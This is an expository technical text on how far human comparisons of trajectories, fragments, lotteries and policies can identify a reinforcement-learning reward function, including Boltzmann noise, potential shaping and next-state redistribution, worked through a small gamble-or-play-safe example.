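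The condition on the discount ensures that, at every step, all the later steps together weigh at least as much as the present one. Without it, no choice of steps adds up to certain shares of the total weight. Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem needs the condition, but a small example shows that we can't drop it entirely. Take a single state with three actions that give rewards of 0, 4 and 10, and let the discount be 0.2. All later rewards together are worth at most 2.5, which is less than the gaps of 4 and 6 between the three rewards. The better of two trajectories is therefore always the one with the larger reward at the first step where their rewards differ. Raising the 4 to 6 doesn't change this, so the ranking of all trajectories stays the same, although the middle reward has moved from 40% to 60% of the way between the lowest and the highest. Examples like this exist for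 every discount below one third. They don't show whether the theorem needs the condition for discounts between one third and one half, but this matters little in practice, where the discount is typically 0.9 or more.

The ranking therefore determines the reward up to equal-start shaping and positive scaling, by the step from returns to rewards that Skalse and Abate prove for all sequences. In this setting, any state may follow any other and the reward can't depend on the next state, so the potential must be the same in every state. Shaping can then only add the same constant to every reward, and if there is a terminal state, that constant must be zero because the terminal state's reward must be zero.

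### What the extra trajectories contribute

A ranking determines much more here than in the original example because no trajectory there contains two prizes, so there is nothing to measure a prize against. Skalse and Abate make the same point about tree-shaped problems, in which trajectories branch and never meet again. In these problems, a suitable choice of rewards can produce any set of returns, including different returns that keep the trajectories in the same order.

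The theorem's additional information comes from trajectories such as one in which the person collects the safe prize, finds herself back at m and collects it again. If the reward for leaving m is 4, this trajectory is worth 3.6 + 3.24 = 6.84, which is less than a win. If the reward is 6, the trajectory is worth 5.4 + 4.86 = 10.26, which is more than a win. Knowing whether she prefers it to a win would tell us which action to choose for her, but the trajectory can't happen. The version with repeated rounds doesn't have this problem, because every sequence of safe rounds, wins and losses is possible.

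Skalse and Abate include the impossible trajectories because a reward function that gets the order right only on the possible ones takes detailed knowledge of the environment to construct and may lead to different behaviour elsewhere. This is a good reason when an engineer specifies a task, but a weaker one when the ranking has to come from a person.

They wanted to find out whether a reward function can make an agent averse to risk. Economists model risk aversion by applying a concave function, such as the square root, to the value of each outcome. This doesn't change the order of the outcomes, so by the theorem no reward function has the transformed values as its returns, unless all returns are equal. This limitation is a problem for anyone who wants to build a cautious agent by adjusting its rewards, but it also allows a ranking to identify the reward.

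A value measured by time may still be wrong for decisions under risk. Suppose a person ranks sure trajectories by their return but ranks lotteries by the expected square root of the return. Her answers about repeated rounds put the safe trajectory 40% of the way from losing to winning. In the original problem, however, she is indifferent between playing safe and a gamble that wins with probability √3.6/√9, or about 0.63, so she refuses an even gamble. A program that learned her reward from the ranking and then maximized the expected return would take that even gamble on her behalf. She violates the assumption behind the lottery theorem, and no one could tell this from her ranking of sure trajectories.

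The measurement also depends on the discount. Suppose her discount is 0.8 per step and the experimenter believes it is 0.9. For her, the first round has 36% of the weight and the first two have 59%, so she ranks playing safe forever above one win followed by losses but below two wins followed by losses. The experimenter thinks these weights are 19% and 34.4%, so he concludes that the reward for leaving m is between 1.9 and 3.44, when it is actually 4.

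### How Boltzmann noise reveals differences in return

Real people make mistakes when they compare trajectories. The usual model of these mistakes is the Boltzmann comparison, also known as the Bradley-Terry model, which methods for training chatbots use as well. The probability that a person chooses trajectory ξ₁ over trajectory ξ₂ is

P = exp(βG(ξ₁)) / [exp(βG(ξ₁)) + exp(βG(ξ₂))].

The number β describes how consistent she is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she chooses the better trajectory more and more reliably. Dividing P by the probability of the opposite choice and taking the logarithm gives

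log[P / (1 − P)] = β[G(ξ₁) − G(ξ₂)].

The left-hand side is the log-odds of her choice. An experimenter who knows β can divide by it to get the difference in return. If he compares every trajectory with one fixed reference trajectory, he learns all the returns up to a common constant, the unknown return of the reference. Skalse and colleagues use this argument to prove that Boltzmann comparisons of whole trajectories identify the reward up to equal-start shaping and a mask of the unreachable transitions (Theorem 3.9).

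In the running example with β = 0.2, the person chooses winning over playing safe with probability 0.747 and playing safe over losing with probability 0.673. The log-odds are 1.08 and 0.72, and dividing by 0.2 gives reward differences of 5.4 and 3.6. The safe trajectory is therefore 3.6/9 = 0.4 of the way from losing to winning, the same value we got from lotteries.

She gets a quarter of the first comparisons wrong and a third of the second, and because the frequency of these mistakes depends on the returns, her answers contain more information than those of someone who never makes a mistake. With β = 2, she would wrongly choose playing safe over winning about once in 49,000 comparisons, and losing over playing safe about once in 1,340. Unlimited data would still reveal 0.4, but a data set of ordinary size would contain little more than the ranking.

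Even with β = 0.2, the experimenter needs many answers. If he asks about each of the two pairs 100 times, the estimate of 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.09, and about one time in eight it comes out above 0.5, which leads him to the wrong action. With 1,000 answers for each pair, this almost never happens. Ten error-free answers about lotteries were enough for a far more precise estimate. (The calculation for noisy comparisons assumes that the answers are independent. A person who remembers her first answer to a question and repeats it will always choose the same option, however small the difference in return.)

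Theorem 3.9 assumes β is known, so its list of undetectable changes omits scaling. Doubling all rewards and halving β leaves every choice probability the same, so if β is unknown, the data don't determine the scale. They still determine the ratio of the two log-odds, and hence the 0.4. Boltzmann comparisons with an unknown β therefore identify exactly as much about the reward function as choices between lotteries do.

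The standard version of the model sets β to 1, which hides this problem without solving it. For the person above, this gives returns of 0.72 for playing safe and 1.8 for winning. Someone with the same reward function who is twice as consistent would get returns of 1.44 and 3.6. If we added up the two people's returns to make a joint decision, the second person would count twice as much, only because she makes fewer mistakes.

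### When the noise model is wrong

Skalse and colleagues warn that their result depends heavily on the exact structure of the noise, and that many other kinds of noise don't carry this cardinal information. Suppose the person chooses correctly more often when the difference is easier to see. Losing looks obviously bad, so she chooses playing safe over losing 90% of the time. Winning and playing safe both look good, so she chooses winning over playing safe only 70% of the time. Her reward function is the same as before, and she usually ranks both pairs correctly. But the log-odds are now 2.20 for playing safe over losing and 0.85 for winning over playing safe. The formula therefore puts the safe trajectory 2.20/3.04 = 0.72 of the way from losing to winning, so the experimenter plays safe when he should gamble.

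The table compares this with other ways of making mistakes. The true indifference probability is 0.4 in every row.

| How she makes mistakes | Chooses win over safe | Chooses safe over lose | Inferred indifference probability | Inferred best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise with β = 0.2 | 0.747 | 0.673 | 0.40 | Gamble |
| Boltzmann noise with β = 1, plus pressing the wrong button one time in ten | 0.896 | 0.879 | 0.48 | Gamble, by a small margin |
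| Wrong one time in ten, whatever the options | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Either |
| Fewer mistakes when the difference is easy to see | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.72 | Play safe |

If she is wrong one time in ten regardless of the options, we can learn only the ranking from her answers. The formula still gives 0.5, and would do so even if the reward for leaving m were 1 or 9. Accidental button presses cause a similar problem when the person is careful, because most of her observed mistakes are then slips of the hand, which don't depend on the returns.

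*Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) found this problem in D-REX, a method that adds different amounts of random noise to a demonstrator's behaviour, ranks the resulting trajectories by the amount of noise, and fits a reward function to the ranking with the Boltzmann formula. The paper proves that with three trajectories, the middle one always gets a return exactly halfway between the other two, because the formula fits a ranking best when it divides the total difference in return equally between neighbouring trajectories. Noise levels of 0%, 50% and 100% therefore lead to the same three returns as levels of 0%, 1% and 100%, although a trajectory with 1% noise should be almost as good as one with none. In the running example, a reward fitted this way would value playing safe and the gamble equally.

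The experimenter can detect that his noise model is wrong by asking about the remaining pair, winning and losing. Under Boltzmann noise, the log-odds of choosing winning over losing must equal the sum of the log-odds for the other two pairs. For the person who chooses correctly 90% of the time on every pair, the model therefore predicts that she chooses winning over losing 98.8% of the time, but she does so only 90% of the time.

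The prediction is 95.5% for the person whose choices depend on how easy the difference is to see. If that is her actual rate, all three rates fit the Boltzmann formula perfectly, but the inferred returns are still wrong. The test can show that her choices follow some consistent scale, but not that the scale is her return. The same is true whenever her log-odds are differences in some increasing function of the return, such as its square root. In problems where rewards add up over time, the experimenter could also check whether the inferred returns are sums of rewards for single transitions. This check doesn't help in the original example, because rewards can be chosen to match any three returns.

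A small departure from the model can change the decision. With β = 0.2, the correct choice rates are 0.747 and 0.673. If each were off by less than four percentage points, they could both be 0.71, and the inferred indifference probability would be 0.5. An experimenter who wants only the ranking can tolerate much larger errors, because the person only has to choose the better trajectory more than half the time.

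### Experts of unknown reliability

When several people supply the comparisons, some may be careful and others careless. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each expert her own value of β, which they call her trust. They assume all experts judge by the same reward function, and they allow trust to be negative. An expert with positive trust tends to choose the better trajectory, one with zero trust chooses at random, and one with negative trust tends to choose the worse one. Answers from an expert with negative trust are still useful, because the learning algorithm can reverse them.

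Allowing negative trust introduces a new ambiguity, because reversing the signs of the reward function and of every expert's trust leaves all choice probabilities unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues prove that if the experts' comparisons overlap and we fix the scale by setting the largest absolute trust value to 1, the comparisons determine trajectory rewards up to an added constant and this sign reversal.

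Suppose that one expert chooses winning over playing safe 74.7% of the time and playing safe over losing 67.3% of the time. A second expert makes the same choices 25.3% and 32.7% of the time. Perhaps winning is best and the second expert gives reversed answers, or perhaps losing is best and the first expert does. Both explanations fit these percentages perfectly and put the safe trajectory 40% of the way from losing to winning. If winning is best, the gamble is worth 4.5 and playing safe 3.6, so we should gamble. If losing is best, they are worth −4.5 and −3.6, so we should play safe.

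The experts' comparisons must overlap because otherwise we can't tell differences in trust from differences in return. If the first expert had compared only winning with playing safe, and the second only playing safe with losing, we would know two log-odds, each a difference in return multiplied by a different unknown trust, and we could not recover even the 0.4.

Hosseini and colleagues choose the sign by assuming that reliable experts outnumber those who give reversed answers. Their algorithm starts with zero reward everywhere and equal trust in every expert, so the larger group determines which way the reward first moves. The algorithm then lowers its trust in experts who disagree with the reward learned so far, and that trust can become negative. In simulations with a reliable majority, the algorithm finds the correct sign about 99% of the time. On four simulated control tasks with noisy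 or reversed experts, it also led to better policies than PEBBLE, an existing method that weights all feedback equally.

The majority assumption and the assumption of a shared reward function both come from outside the data. An expert who consistently prefers losing to winning might be giving reversed answers, or she might want something different from the others. In both cases, the model reverses her answers and counts them as evidence for the majority's reward.

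## Lotteries over partial trajectories

A whole trajectory runs from a starting state to the end, so someone who compares only whole trajectories never has to value a single step on its own. A fragment is a finite piece of a trajectory that can begin in any state and stop after any number of steps. It can also be empty, containing a state but no steps. If a person compares lotteries over fragments and judges each fragment only by the rewards in it, her choices reveal potentials that can't be recovered from her choices between lotteries over whole trajectories.

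Potential shaping changes the return of an n-step fragment from s₀ to sₙ by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). Both terms can differ between fragments, so shaping can change preferences between lotteries over fragments. For the empty fragment, n is 0 and the first and last states are the same, so the terms cancel. Its return is 0 under every reward function, so the experimenter can use it as a fixed zero point.

In the running example, the potential of 2 at m changes the reward for arriving at m from 0 to 1.8 and the reward for leaving it from 4 to 2. A person with the original rewards is indifferent between the safe step on its own and no step at all, while a person with the shaped rewards prefers the step. The first person finds leaving m as good as a 40% chance of leaving w, with nothing otherwise, and the second finds it as good as a 20% chance.

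Preferences over lotteries of partial trajectories determine the reward function except for its scale and the rewards of impossible transitions. In the example, where six rewards matter, these lotteries identify five numbers, compared with one for lotteries over whole trajectories. In the problem with 100 states and 792 rewards, they identify 791 numbers, compared with 692.

The fragments must differ in length for this to work. If each has exactly one step, a constant bonus for every step is undetectable, as it is for whole trajectories of equal length. Comparing a one-step fragment with either an empty fragment or a two-step fragment reveals the bonus. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens in general when an experimenter limits fragment length.

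### The Markov Reward Theorem

So far we have assumed that the person values a fragment by its discounted return. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) derive this from her preferences. The hypothesis is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's claim that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximizing the expected sum of a reward, and they look for the exact conditions under which it holds. In their setup, the person has preferences over lotteries of finite histories, including the empty one. A history is a sequence of transitions, and any transition may follow any other, because they treat goals as prior to any particular environment.

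Her preferences satisfy the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern and one further axiom exactly when there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 for each transition t, such that she ranks lotteries by the expected value of a utility u with

u(empty) = 0 and u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

The reward is unique up to positive scaling. If the discount is the same for every transition, applying the second equation repeatedly gives the discounted return of the history.

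The fifth axiom concerns the effect of putting a transition t in front of two histories A and B. It requires that she prefers "t, then A" to "t, then B" by γ(t) times as much as she prefers A to B. A statement about how much she prefers something seems to need utilities, but Bowling and colleagues express it as an indifference between two lotteries:

- "t, then A" with probability 1/(1 + γ), and B otherwise;
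- "t, then B" with probability 1/(1 + γ), and A otherwise.

Let t be the safe step to m, A the final step out of m, and B the empty history. With γ = 0.9, the two probabilities are 0.526 and 0.474, and both lotteries are worth 1.89. The first gives her the safe step and then the prize of 4, discounted to 3.6, with probability 0.526, so its value is 0.526 × 3.6. The second gives her the safe step alone with probability 0.526 and the prize immediately with probability 0.474, so its value is 0.474 × 4.

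An experimenter can find a subject's unknown discount γ by varying the first probability, q, until she is indifferent between the two lotteries. The transition t occurs with probability q in both, so its reward cancels. She is then comparing a prize delayed by one step with probability q to the same prize without delay with probability 1 − q. She is indifferent when qγ = 1 − q, so γ = (1 − q)/q. Indifference at q = 0.526 means a discount of 0.9, and someone who doesn't mind the delay is indifferent at q = 0.5. The method requires only that she isn't indifferent between A and B.

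The axiom is also testable, because it requires the answer for a given t to be the same for every A and B. The usual model, with a single discount for everything, requires the same answer for every t.

With the axiom in place, the proof of the theorem is short. The first four axioms give a utility function, and setting the utility of the empty history to 0 removes its arbitrary constant. Let r(t) be the utility of t alone. Taking B to be the empty history, the axiom's indifference becomes, after multiplying by 1 + γ(t),

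u(t, then h) + γ(t) × 0 = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

which is the equation we want. Bowling and colleagues also outline an algorithm that asks about each transition once and twice in a row. Because u(t, then t) is (1 + γ(t))r(t), the ratio of the two utilities gives the discount whenever the reward isn't zero. For a step with zero reward, such as the safe step, both utilities are 0 and the experimenter needs the lotteries above.

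Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derive the same uniqueness result from memorylessness, using only trajectories in which each step starts where the previous one ended. Memorylessness is slightly weaker than the fifth axiom. It requires that putting t in front never reverses a preference, so the multiplier can exceed 1 and a prize can be worth more if it comes later. The tourist who doesn't want to see the same museum twice violates both memorylessness and the fifth axiom.

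Their additivity axiom is stronger. It allows the two options to be lotteries that contain the same past, followed by different continuations, alongside other outcomes that don't contain it. The axiom requires that replacing that past with another in both lotteries does not change the preference. A person with a discount of 0.9 violates this. For example, she may have to choose between two options that each depend on a coin flip. Under option X, heads gives her the final step out of m and tails gives her nothing. Under option Y, heads gives her nothing and tails gives her a 95% chance of the final step out of m. X is worth 2 and Y is worth 1.9, so she takes X. If the safe step is added before the heads outcome under both options, X falls to 1.8 while Y stays at 1.9, and she switches to Y. Bowling and colleagues prove that additivity, added to the first four axioms, is equivalent to their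 own axiom with a discount of 1, which gives the undiscounted sum of rewards.

### Comparing fragments without lotteries

The empty fragment is just as useful when the person makes noisy comparisons. If she follows the Boltzmann formula, her log-odds of choosing a single transition over the empty fragment are β times that transition's reward, because the empty fragment has a return of 0. With β = 0.2, she chooses leaving w over nothing 88% of the time, leaving m over nothing 69% of the time, and arriving at m over nothing half the time. If the reward were shaped with a potential of 2 at m, she would choose leaving m over nothing 60% of the time and arriving there 59% of the time. Skalse and colleagues use these comparisons to prove that Boltzmann comparisons of fragments identify the reward up to a mask of the impossible transitions, with no ambiguity from shaping or scaling (Theorem 3.8).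 As with whole trajectories, the scale is fixed only if we know β.

For error-free comparisons, Theorem 3.10 gives only bounds on how much the reward can change without changing the ranking of fragments. Positive scaling and changes to the rewards of impossible transitions always preserve the ranking. At most, it is also preserved by changes that maintain the order of the rewards and keep zero at zero. Any other change would alter how a single transition ranks against another transition or against the empty fragment.

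The running example lies between these bounds. Its fragments are worth 10 (leaving w), 9 (gambling, then leaving w), 4 (leaving m), 3.6 (playing safe, then leaving m) and 0 (everything else). Ties with the empty fragment show that every arrival, and leaving l, has a reward of 0, so the ranking rules out all shaping. But the reward for leaving m can be anything between 0 and 9 without changing the order. The best action changes when this reward crosses 5, so even a perfect ranking of all fragments doesn't determine whether to gamble.

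To show that a ranking can reveal much more, Skalse and colleagues use a problem with one state and two actions. Action a₁ gives a reward of 1 and action a₂ gives 1 + γ. Taking a₁ twice also gives 1 + γ, so the person is indifferent between a₁ twice and a₂ once. Any reward function with the same ranking must therefore satisfy

R(a₂) = (1 + γ)R(a₁),

and R(a₁) must be positive because she prefers a₁ to nothing. Only the scale is left. (The published proof prints this equation with the two actions exchanged. With γ = 0.9, that version would require 1 to equal 1.9 × 1.9, or 3.61, so it must be a slip.)

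For the opposite extreme they use a problem with a single rewarded step. This example shows little, because changing the size of the one positive reward only changes the scale. A clearer example is the running example without its first step, so that a trajectory starts at m, w or l and ends after one step. The fragments are then worth 4, 10 and 0, no fragment contains two prizes, and the ranking is compatible with any reward between 0 and 10 for leaving m.

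### What a person expects to happen next

All these results assume that a person judges a fragment only by the rewards in it. In the example, the person would then have to be indifferent between an empty fragment at w, one step from a prize of 10, and an empty fragment at l, where the next step earns nothing. Most people would surely prefer to be at w, because they think about what happens next.

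*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) illustrates this objection with a robot looking for treasure, where every step carries a small penalty. A person may prefer a two-step fragment to a one-step fragment because it leaves the robot closer to the treasure, even though it incurs twice the penalty. Which position she considers closer depends on her beliefs about the map. Similarly, a chess player likes a fragment in which her side captures the queen, even if she only cares about winning. Marklund and Van Roy also cite 2017 experiments by Paul Christiano and colleagues, in which reward functions were learned on the assumption that people look only at the rewards in a fragment. The learned functions turned out to include rewards that people were anticipating.

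There are three main models of how a person scores a fragment. The partial return is the sum of the rewards in the fragment. The cumulative advantage is the sum of the advantages of its actions. An action's advantage is the expected return after taking it minus the expected return under the best policy, so it is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. The negative of the cumulative advantage is the regret that W. Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. The bootstrapped return is the partial return plus the value V that the person attaches to the last state, with V discounted according to the fragment's length.

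If a person in the running example expects optimal play after each fragment, she values the start at 4.5, m at 4, w at 10 and l at 0. The table gives her score for each fragment under the three models.

| Fragment | Partial return | Cumulative advantage | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, no step | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Start, safe, m | 0 | −0.9 | 3.6 |
| Start, gamble, w | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Start, gamble, l | 0 | 0 | 0 |
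| Leaving m | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Leaving w | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Leaving l | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who judges by cumulative advantage gives a lucky gamble and an unlucky one the same score, because the decision was the same. We can tell from such scores which actions were mistakes, which is why regret could identify the best policy in the previous section, but we can tell little else. Skalse and colleagues prove that even the exact advantages under optimal play identify the reward only up to potential shaping and next-state redistribution. Next-state redistribution changes the rewards for the possible outcomes of an action while keeping their average the same. So if people judge fragments by regret, the ambiguity from potential shaping returns, and next-state redistribution adds another.

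### When the learner ignores expectations

Most methods that learn from fragments assume that the person values them by their partial return. Suppose the person instead uses the bootstrapped return, and the learner estimates the reward of each step by comparing it with the empty fragment in the same state, as in the proof of Theorem 3.8. The learner assumes that the empty fragment is worth 0, but at the start the person values it at 4.5. The learner therefore infers a reward of 3.6 − 4.5 = −0.9 for arriving at m, 9 − 4.5 = 4.5 for arriving at w, and 0 − 4.5 = −4.5 for arriving at l. It infers 4 − 4 = 0 for leaving m, and also 0 for leaving w or l.

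Each inferred reward equals R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the true reward shaped with the person's value function as the potential. The shaping removes the prizes and moves all the reward to the first step, but it preserves every choice between lotteries over whole trajectories, because the returns of playing safe, winning and losing are −0.9, 4.5 and −4.5, each exactly 4.5 below the true return.

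The learner does worse if it stores one reward per action, as many implementations do, because it must then give both outcomes of gambling the same reward. If wins and losses are equally common in its data, gambling gets the average of 4.5 and −4.5, which is 0, and playing safe gets −0.9. These values are the advantages of the two actions, but the learner treats them as rewards.

Mistaking the advantage for the reward doesn't change which policy is best in the original problem. Marklund and Van Roy, building on work by Knox and colleagues, prove that replacing the reward with the advantage lowers every policy's value from a given state by the same amount, as long as the transition probabilities stay the same. In the example, this amount is 4.5, so the value of gambling falls from 4.5 to 0 and the value of playing safe falls from 3.6 to −0.9. This guarantee no longer applies if the chance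 of winning drops to 0.2, because the transition probabilities change.

| Reward function | Value of playing safe | Value of gambling, chance 0.5 | Value of gambling, chance 0.2 | Best action at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.6 | 4.5 | 1.8 | Safe |
| Inferred, one number per transition | −0.9 | 0 | −2.7 | Safe |
| Inferred, one number per action | −0.9 | 0 | 0 | Gamble |

If the learned reward has one number per transition, gambling is still worth 1.8 less than playing safe, as it is under the true reward. But when it has one number per action, the reward for gambling includes the old odds, so the learner keeps gambling and gets a true expected return of 1.8 instead of 3.6.

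Even at the original odds, storing one number per action makes the result depend on which pairs of fragments the experimenter shows. If the experimenter often pairs the safe step with a losing gamble, the person mostly chooses the safe step, and the learner ranks playing safe above gambling. Often pairing it with a winning gamble produces the opposite ranking. Marklund and Van Roy show that such a selection can reverse the inferred order of two actions even when the person's expectations are correct.

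The partial-return model also has a problem with comparisons between fragments that begin in different states. The person prefers being left at w to being left at l, but the model gives both empty fragments a return of 0 under every reward function. No reward function fits all her answers, so the learner has to compromise between them.

### Separating goals from expectations

A learner that assumes the bootstrapped return can avoid these problems by estimating both a reward r and a value V from the same choices. In the example, the person's choices between empty fragments show how she values each state, relative to a value of 0 for the terminal state. The reward for a step is the score of the fragment containing only that step, minus 0.9 times the value of the state where it ends. This gives 3.6 − 0.9 × 4 = 0 for the safe step and 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 for gambling and winning. The rewards for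 leaving m, w and l are 4, 10 and 0. The learner recovers the true rewards, on whatever scale the data allow, without assuming that her values are correct.

Marklund and Van Roy prove a general result of this kind, their Alignment Theorem, for rewards that depend on the state and the action. It connects a person's preferences between single fragments, which an experimenter can ask about, to her preferences between lotteries over infinite trajectories, which an experimenter can't. Instead of fixing the discount factor γ, they let it approach 1. A lottery with a higher average reward per step is then always better, and lotteries with the same average are ranked by the sum, over all steps, of the reward minus that average.

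The theorem has two axioms:

- Some reward function represents her preferences between lotteries over infinite trajectories.
- She has in mind some policy and some transition probabilities for the future, and prefers one fragment to another exactly when she prefers the lottery that continues the first in this way to the lottery that continues the second.

The imagined future must have long-run state frequencies that don't depend on where it begins, but it doesn't have to be accurate. Under these axioms, some pair of functions r and V represents her preferences between fragments by bootstrapped return. In any such pair, r also represents her preferences between lotteries over infinite trajectories.

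The proof constructs one such pair by subtracting the average reward of her imagined future from every reward. The value of a state is then the finite total by which she expects the rewards from there on to exceed that average. The average depends on her beliefs, but it is the same at every step, and subtracting a constant from every reward can't change a preference between trajectories that all go on forever. Everything else that depends on her beliefs goes into V.

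Comparisons of single fragments are enough, even though the original example needed lotteries to find the 0.4. Marklund and Van Roy explain that a long trajectory can take the place of a lottery, as in the repeated rounds of the previous section. The experimenter may therefore need very long fragments, unless he knows the form of the noise in her answers. If he knows the noise is Boltzmann, short fragments can suffice.

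They tested this in a simulation on a five-by-five grid. Two simulated people want a robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, with a reward of 1 in that corner and 0 elsewhere. One of them knows that the walls are solid. The other believes that the robot can leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side, so she thinks the other corners are close to the goal. Each person compares pairs of short random walks, choosing by bootstrapped return with Boltzmann noise. A learner that fits r and V together recovers roughly the same reward function from both people. It needs about 15,000 comparisons to reach a typical error of 0.1, measured after rescaling the learned rewards to run from 0 to 1.

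That is a lot of questions for 25 cells. The simulated people choose exactly as the learner assumes, so the experiment tests how fast the method learns, not whether people judge this way. Larger values slow learning. When Marklund and Van Roy multiplied one person's value function by 2, 4 or 8, differences between the values of the fragments' end states increasingly outweighed the rewards along the way. Comparing only fragments that end in the same state largely solves this because the values cancel, as Knox and colleagues had already noticed. With a discount below 1, the fragments must also have the same length, unless they end in the terminal state, whose value is 0. For such pairs, the partial return and the bootstrapped return give the same choices, so the experimenter doesn't need to know which one the person uses.

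Learning with the bootstrapped return also works if the person judges by partial return, since the learner can set V to 0 everywhere, but it doesn't help if she judges by regret and has false beliefs. Suppose the chance of winning is 0.2 and the learner knows this, but she thinks it is 0.5. She then gives gambling an advantage of 0 and playing safe an advantage of −0.9. A learner that assumes the partial or bootstrapped return treats these advantages as rewards and gambles. A learner that assumes regret looks for a reward function that makes gambling the best action when the chance of winning is 0.2, so it gambles too. If she had judged by bootstrapped return with the same false belief, her value for the start state would have contained the error, and a learner that assumes the bootstrapped return would have recovered the prizes of 4, 10 and 0 and played safe.

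The theorem also assumes that her beliefs about the future are fixed. But she may become more optimistic about gambling after watching a fragment in which the gamble succeeds, and the value she assigns to the start will then depend on that fragment. Marklund and Van Roy suggest modelling her as uncertain about the transition probabilities, so that each fragment can change her beliefs.

They also suggest adding a term for the state in which a fragment begins. This would cover people who judge a fragment by how much it improves the situation, and give less credit for a prize that was already one step away. But the extra term would make the reward less identifiable. If we shape r with a potential Φ and subtract Φ from V, the score of every fragment changes by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is its first state. In the bootstrapped model, we can detect this change by comparing fragments with different first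 states. A free term for the first state can absorb the change, making potential shaping undetectable again.

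## Comparing policies, and reusing the reward in a changed environment

An experimenter can also describe two policies to a person and ask which she would rather have act for her. Each policy produces a lottery over trajectories, so if she ranks policies by expected return, her answers follow from her choices between lotteries. Her answers contain less information than those choices, because a policy controls only the actions, and the environment determines the probabilities of their outcomes. In the running example, every policy wins as often as it loses, so none can produce the lottery with a 40% chance of winning that revealed how much she values the safe trajectory.

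Suppose we lower the reward for the step into w by 4 and raise the reward for the step into l by 4. Winning now has a return of 5 instead of 9, and losing has a return of 4 instead of 0. The gamble is still worth 4.5, and playing safe is still worth 3.6. A policy that gambles with probability g is worth 3.6 + 0.9g under both reward functions, so no comparison of policies reveals the change. Comparing lotteries can reveal it, because their probabilities don't have to match the environment's. With the original rewards, she prefers the safe trajectory to a 20% chance of winning and an 80% chance of losing (3.6 against 1.8). With the altered rewards, she prefers the lottery, which is now worth 4.2.

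Skalse and colleagues call a change of this kind "S′-redistribution", and a plainer name is next-state redistribution. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ differ by it when, for every state s and action a,

Σ P(s′ | s, a) R₁(s, a, s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) R₂(s, a, s′),

where the sums run over the next states s′. The reward for each outcome can change by any amount, as long as the average under the current transition probabilities stays the same. Impossible transitions have no weight in this average, so masking them is a special case. If an action has only one possible result, the reward for that result can't change.

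### What a ranking of all policies determines

Joar Skalse shows in his 2025 doctoral thesis that, if every state is reachable, two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, next-state redistribution and positive scaling. Skalse and colleagues had earlier left open exactly what can be learned about the reward from a ranking of policies.

These changes preserve the ranking of policies. Redistribution leaves every policy's expected return unchanged, and scaling multiplies all expected returns by the same number. Shaping lowers each policy's expected return by the average of Φ over the starting states, which is the same for every policy. Shaping with any potential therefore preserves the ranking of policies, as it did for lotteries that had to respect a coin toss over the starting states. When lotteries can mix starting states freely,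 only equal-start shaping preserves their ranking.

For the converse, suppose R and R′ rank all policies the same way. For any coin toss between two policies, there is a single policy with the same expected discounted count of each transition. We can therefore mix policies as we mix trajectories, and the argument with two reference points shows that the expected returns J and J′ satisfy J′ = cJ − k for some positive c.

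Now take a policy π that gives every action some probability in every state. If we make π take action a in state s slightly more often, its expected return changes in proportion to two things: how often π visits s, and the advantage of a, which is the expected return after a minus the expected return of following π from s. The frequency of visits doesn't depend on the reward, and the constant k drops out of any change. So each action must have the same advantage under cR as under R′. Let V and V′ be the expected returns of π from each state under cR and R′, and let E be the average over next states. Then

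E[cR(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s) = E[R′(s, a, S′) + γV′(S′)] − V′(s).

Setting Φ = V − V′ and rearranging gives

E[R′(s, a, S′)] = E[cR(s, a, S′) + γΦ(S′) − Φ(s)].

So R′ has the same average as cR shaped with Φ, for every state and action. Any remaining difference is next-state redistribution, which completes the proof. Skalse gives a longer proof that counts dimensions to show that redistribution, together with shaping by a potential that averages zero at the start, spans the space of changes that leave every policy's expected return the same.

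In the running example, choices between lotteries left five of six directions undetectable, and comparing policies cannot detect the sixth, redistribution, either. A ranking of all policies therefore identifies no numbers, only that gambling is better than playing safe. The larger problem with 100 states has 396 combinations of a non-terminal state and an action, each with two possible outcomes, so redistribution adds 396 undetectable directions. For the 792 rewards that matter, choices between lotteries identify 692 numbers, and a ranking of all policies identifies 296.

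An expert who chooses actions with Boltzmann noise reveals slightly more about the reward than the ranking does. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if we know β, her behaviour identifies the reward up to potential shaping and next-state redistribution, so the reward's scale is no longer ambiguous. In the example, with β = 1, she would gamble 71% of the time. The log-odds of that rate are 0.9, which is the difference in value between the two actions.

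Someone who needs only the best policy can tolerate more ambiguity than this. But learning programs often fail to find the best policy in large problems, and then it matters whether an improvement under the learned reward is also an improvement under the true one. To guarantee that, it isn't enough that the two reward functions never rank two options in opposite orders. Suppose the example had a third option, waiting, worth 2 under the true reward and 3.6 under the learned one, while the other two options had the same value under both. The true reward ranks playing safe above waiting, and the learned one treats them as equally good, so no two options are ranked in opposite orders. Now consider a policy that gambles with probability 0.1 and otherwise waits. Its expected return is 3.69 under the learned reward and 2.25 under the true one. Switching to it from playing safe would raise the learned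 return by 0.09 but lower the true return by 1.35.

Skalse proves that this is unavoidable. If two reward functions rank policies differently, and neither is indifferent between all policies, then some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other.

### When the odds change

In the example, suppose the chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Under the true reward, the gamble is worth 1.8 and playing safe is worth 3.6, so the person should play safe. Under the reward with −4 for the step into w and +4 for the step into l, the gamble is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2, so she should gamble. Comparing policies at the old odds could not have distinguished these two reward functions.

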